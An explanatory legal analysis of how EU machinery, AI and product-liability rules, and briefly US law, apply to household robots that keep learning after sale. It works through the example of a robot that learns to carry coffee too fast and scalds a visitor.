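The Machinery Regulation may not cover a robot like NEO. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. Its preamble gives the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi. NEO also does laundry and has a wireless connection, so its maker could argue that it is an appliance too.

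Reading the Machinery Regulation's exclusion to cover household robots would be generous, because the exclusion suits stationary, enclosed machines. Safety standards writers seem to disagree with that reading. Genorma's *prEN ISO 13482*, a catalogue entry for the draft European standard on service robots, links that standard to the Regulation.

If NEO were classed as an appliance, the machinery rules on learning would not apply to it. The AI Act's high-risk rules probably would not apply either, because the law on radio equipment lets makers assess ordinary safety risks themselves. The general law on consumer products would still require the maker to consider how learning affects safety, but in much less detail.

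### What counts as self-evolving behaviour

If the robot counts as machinery, the strictest rules apply to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of this term, and warns that it covers far more than many engineers would assume. The preamble refers to machines that learn new actions, and exempts software from outside assessment if it can't learn or evolve and only carries out certain automated functions.

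A robot whose policy changes with its owner's corrections clearly counts as a product that keeps learning after sale. Having a switch that forbids stacking plates is not enough to count. A robot with a preference memory is harder to classify, because the stored notes change its behaviour but not its neural network. Excluding it would be odd, since a robot that hurries because of a note is as dangerous as one that hurries because of new weights.

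Another hard case is a network that the maker trained and then froze, so that it can no longer learn. A narrow reading would exclude it, but Intertek's warning suggests that makers shouldn't rely on that reading.

### Duties for a machine that learns

The Machinery Regulation requires makers, before they sell a robot, to assess the risks that could arise from the "intended evolution of its behaviour" and from planned software updates. They must also allow for consumers' lack of professional knowledge. The maker of a home robot should therefore work out in advance what happens if an owner keeps praising the robot for speed.

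The regulation's annex of safety requirements adds three duties for the control systems of self-evolving machines:

- The system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data about the safety decisions that its software makes, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

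*The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the farm machinery trade body CEMA, explains that the software must store data each time it makes such a decision. The duty to allow correction covers only safety, so it does not give owners a right to a robot that learns their preferences, such as how to fold towels.

These duties suit a robot mower, which has one task and a fenced lawn. A humanoid's "defined task" is much less clear. If the maker defines it as household chores, almost nothing lies outside it, but if the maker lists each chore, the robot can't learn a new one from its owner without going beyond the list. A robot that learns to carry coffee faster stays within both its task and its movement space. To prevent such a change, the maker has to rely on its risk assessment and the regulation's general safety requirements.

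### When an outside body must assess the robot

Makers can assess most machines themselves, but according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, six categories require outside assessment. One category is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The rule also covers such systems built into machines. A safety function helps to eliminate or reduce a risk, and its failure could increase that risk.

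The need for an outside assessment therefore depends on which part of the robot learns:

| Part of the robot | Does it keep learning? | Does it perform a safety function? | Outside assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that learns how to fold towels | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed speed limit for hot drinks | No | Yes | No |
| Detector that keeps learning to recognise people and stops the robot near them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
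| The same detector, frozen before sale | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Model that learns how fast to carry drinks, with no separate limit | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

If nothing else limits the robot's speed, the model in the last system determines how much danger a person in the hallway is in, even though the maker could call it a convenience feature. Adding a fixed speed limit would avoid a dispute over the label and possibly the cost of an outside assessment. The rule therefore gives makers a financial reason to keep safety limits separate from learning, in line with good design.

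### The AI Act after the July changes

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats a system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by certain safety laws and needs an outside assessment. In a home robot, the learning detector would qualify as high-risk, but the towel-folding model would not.

The July amendment clarified that AI counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger people, but not if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or performance. This wording leaves a gap for a robot that learns to hurry, because a model that does what its owner rewarded has not obviously failed.

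The amendment also means that only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as having been moved rather than dropped.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI system fails to recognise a person and never brakes. Nobody can find out whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because there is no record. Ståhl and Romani argue that technical standards can't replace the legal protections that will be missing until 2028. They are right about the AI-specific requirements, which will arrive a year later than planned. But the Machinery Regulation's duty to record safety decisions begins in January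 2027, so a forklift with a self-evolving brake should have a record. If the maker froze the brake's software before sale, whether the duty applies depends on the uncertain definition of "self-evolving".

Two of the AI Act's rules specifically concern high-risk systems that keep learning. One of them, Article 15(4), requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Astro's first Hangout feature had such a loop, which kept sending the robot back to the same rooms, although it wasn't a high-risk system. The rule fits less well when a robot speeds up because its owner actually prefers it to move faster.

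Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes planned in advance don't count as a substantial modification if the maker describes them in its technical documents and includes them in the first assessment. The system then needs no new assessment for those changes. For example, a maker could test a robot carrying drinks at every speed from 0.3 to 0.8 metres per second and document that range. The robot could then learn any speed within it, but 1.2 metres per second would be outside the plan.

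The Commission must carry over the requirements that include the feedback-loop rule, but it doesn't have to carry over Article 43(4) of the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation has a rough equivalent to that article, because it defines a substantial modification as one the maker did not foresee or plan. A maker might claim to have foreseen anything a robot could learn. But it must also assess the risks of how it intends the robot's behaviour to evolve, so a maker that made such a broad claim would have to show an equally broad risk assessment.

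A robot could also count as high-risk because it can recognise emotions. If its maker designs it to infer from people's faces that they dislike the noise of stacked plates, the AI Act's rules could apply to it directly from 2 December 2027. Models already on sale by then need not meet those rules until their design changes significantly. It's unclear how much learning would count as such a change.

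### ISO 13482

Laws like these rarely set numerical limits, such as a maximum speed or force. Makers look for those in standards, and the main one for home robots is ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. In June 2026, a final draft of its replacement was in the approval phase at ISO, the international standards organisation, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/FDIS 13482* listed it as unpublished.

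The new edition covers service robots for personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical robots. ISO's summary mentions physical contact between people and robots and the reliability of safety systems, but not learning. The standard will have its full legal effect in Europe only after ISO approves it and the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal. Authorities will then presume that a robot that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Makers may use other methods, but must show that these are safe.

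### When a learning robot is defective

Compensation for injuries falls under a separate law from these safety rules, the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). People can claim without proving that the maker was careless, but they must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same date to implement it in national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older products generally remain under the 1985 directive.

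A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that the original proposal listed a product's ability to keep learning among the factors for courts to consider, along with its foreseeable use and misuse. The final directive adds the product's ability to acquire new features after sale to that list. Its preamble states that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

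A maker can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. A maker that can still send updates to a robot has control in this sense.

This responsibility normally ends ten years after the product goes on the market, so for a robot sold in March 2027 it would end in March 2037. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. People whose injuries take years to appear have up to 25 years. Within these limits, an injured person has three years to sue after finding out about the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

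An owner might disconnect the robot from the internet and leave it learning on its own. If the robot then injured someone, the maker could argue that it had lost control of the software. The injured person's best reply would be that the robot was defective when it was sold, because it could learn something dangerous.

### A visitor scalded by coffee

Suppose a family buys a robot in March 2027 that carries coffee at 0.6 metres per second. The owner gives it a thumbs up whenever the coffee arrives quickly, and by June it has learned to travel at 1.2. One morning a visitor steps out of a doorway half a metre in front of it. The robot can slow down by 1 metre per second each second without spilling. Braking at that rate, it would have stopped within 18 centimetres at its old speed, but it now needs 72. It brakes harder to avoid hitting the visitor, and the coffee spills and scalds her arm.

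She would probably claim against the maker. Her strongest argument is that the robot was already defective when it was sold, because ordinary praise could make it unsafe with hot liquids. The maker would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen such praise, since it provided the thumbs-up button. If the maker is outside the EU, she can also claim against the company that imported the robot. A separate company that supplied a defective model could be liable too.

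The directive doesn't make the owner liable for simply using the robot. The visitor could sue the owner under national law, usually by proving carelessness, but using a button as intended probably wouldn't be careless. Ignoring a clear warning about hot drinks could be. Even then, the maker would owe the visitor full compensation and could only try to recover some of it from the owner. The visitor's own carelessness could reduce the amount, for example if she had grabbed at the mug.

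If the coffee had scalded the owner instead, the maker might argue that the owner's praise contributed to the accident. The directive allows the maker's liability to be reduced if the injured person was at fault, but it doesn't settle whether giving honest feedback can count as fault.

The visitor's case would depend heavily on records that the maker or the robot holds:

| Evidence | What it could show | Possible problem |
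|---|---|---|
| Speed and camera data from before the spill | Whether the old speed would have prevented the accident | The robot may have deleted it |
| History of ratings and learned speeds | Whether praise or a broken sensor caused the higher speed | The recording duty covers safety decisions, and this may not count |
| Record of safety decisions | Whether a speed limit was active | Its required storage period is only one year |
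| Maker's risk assessment | Whether the maker had considered praise for speed | She may need a court order to see it |

The Machinery Regulation requires the record of safety decisions only so that authorities can check the machine, but the injured visitor can still ask a court to order the maker to disclose it if she first presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. If the maker refuses to comply, the court must presume that the robot was defective, although the maker can try to prove otherwise. The same presumption can apply if the robot lacks a recording function that the law requires. She has three years to sue, but she should ask for the records within one year.

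Even with complete records, it may be unclear whether 1.2 metres per second was too fast. People carry coffee at about that speed when they walk, and they sometimes spill it. The court would have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect more care from a robot than from a person. A limit in the new ISO 13482 could influence that decision. The AI requirements due by August 2028 would come too late for a robot sold in 2027.

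### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour. A company can sell a household robot without a federal safety assessment, but it must promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission can then seek a recall.

Compensation depends mainly on state law. In many states the scalded visitor would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A fixed speed limit for carrying hot drinks is an obvious candidate and would cost the maker very little. American courts also give both sides wide access to each other's documents before trial, so she might find it easier to get the robot's records, if the maker had kept any.
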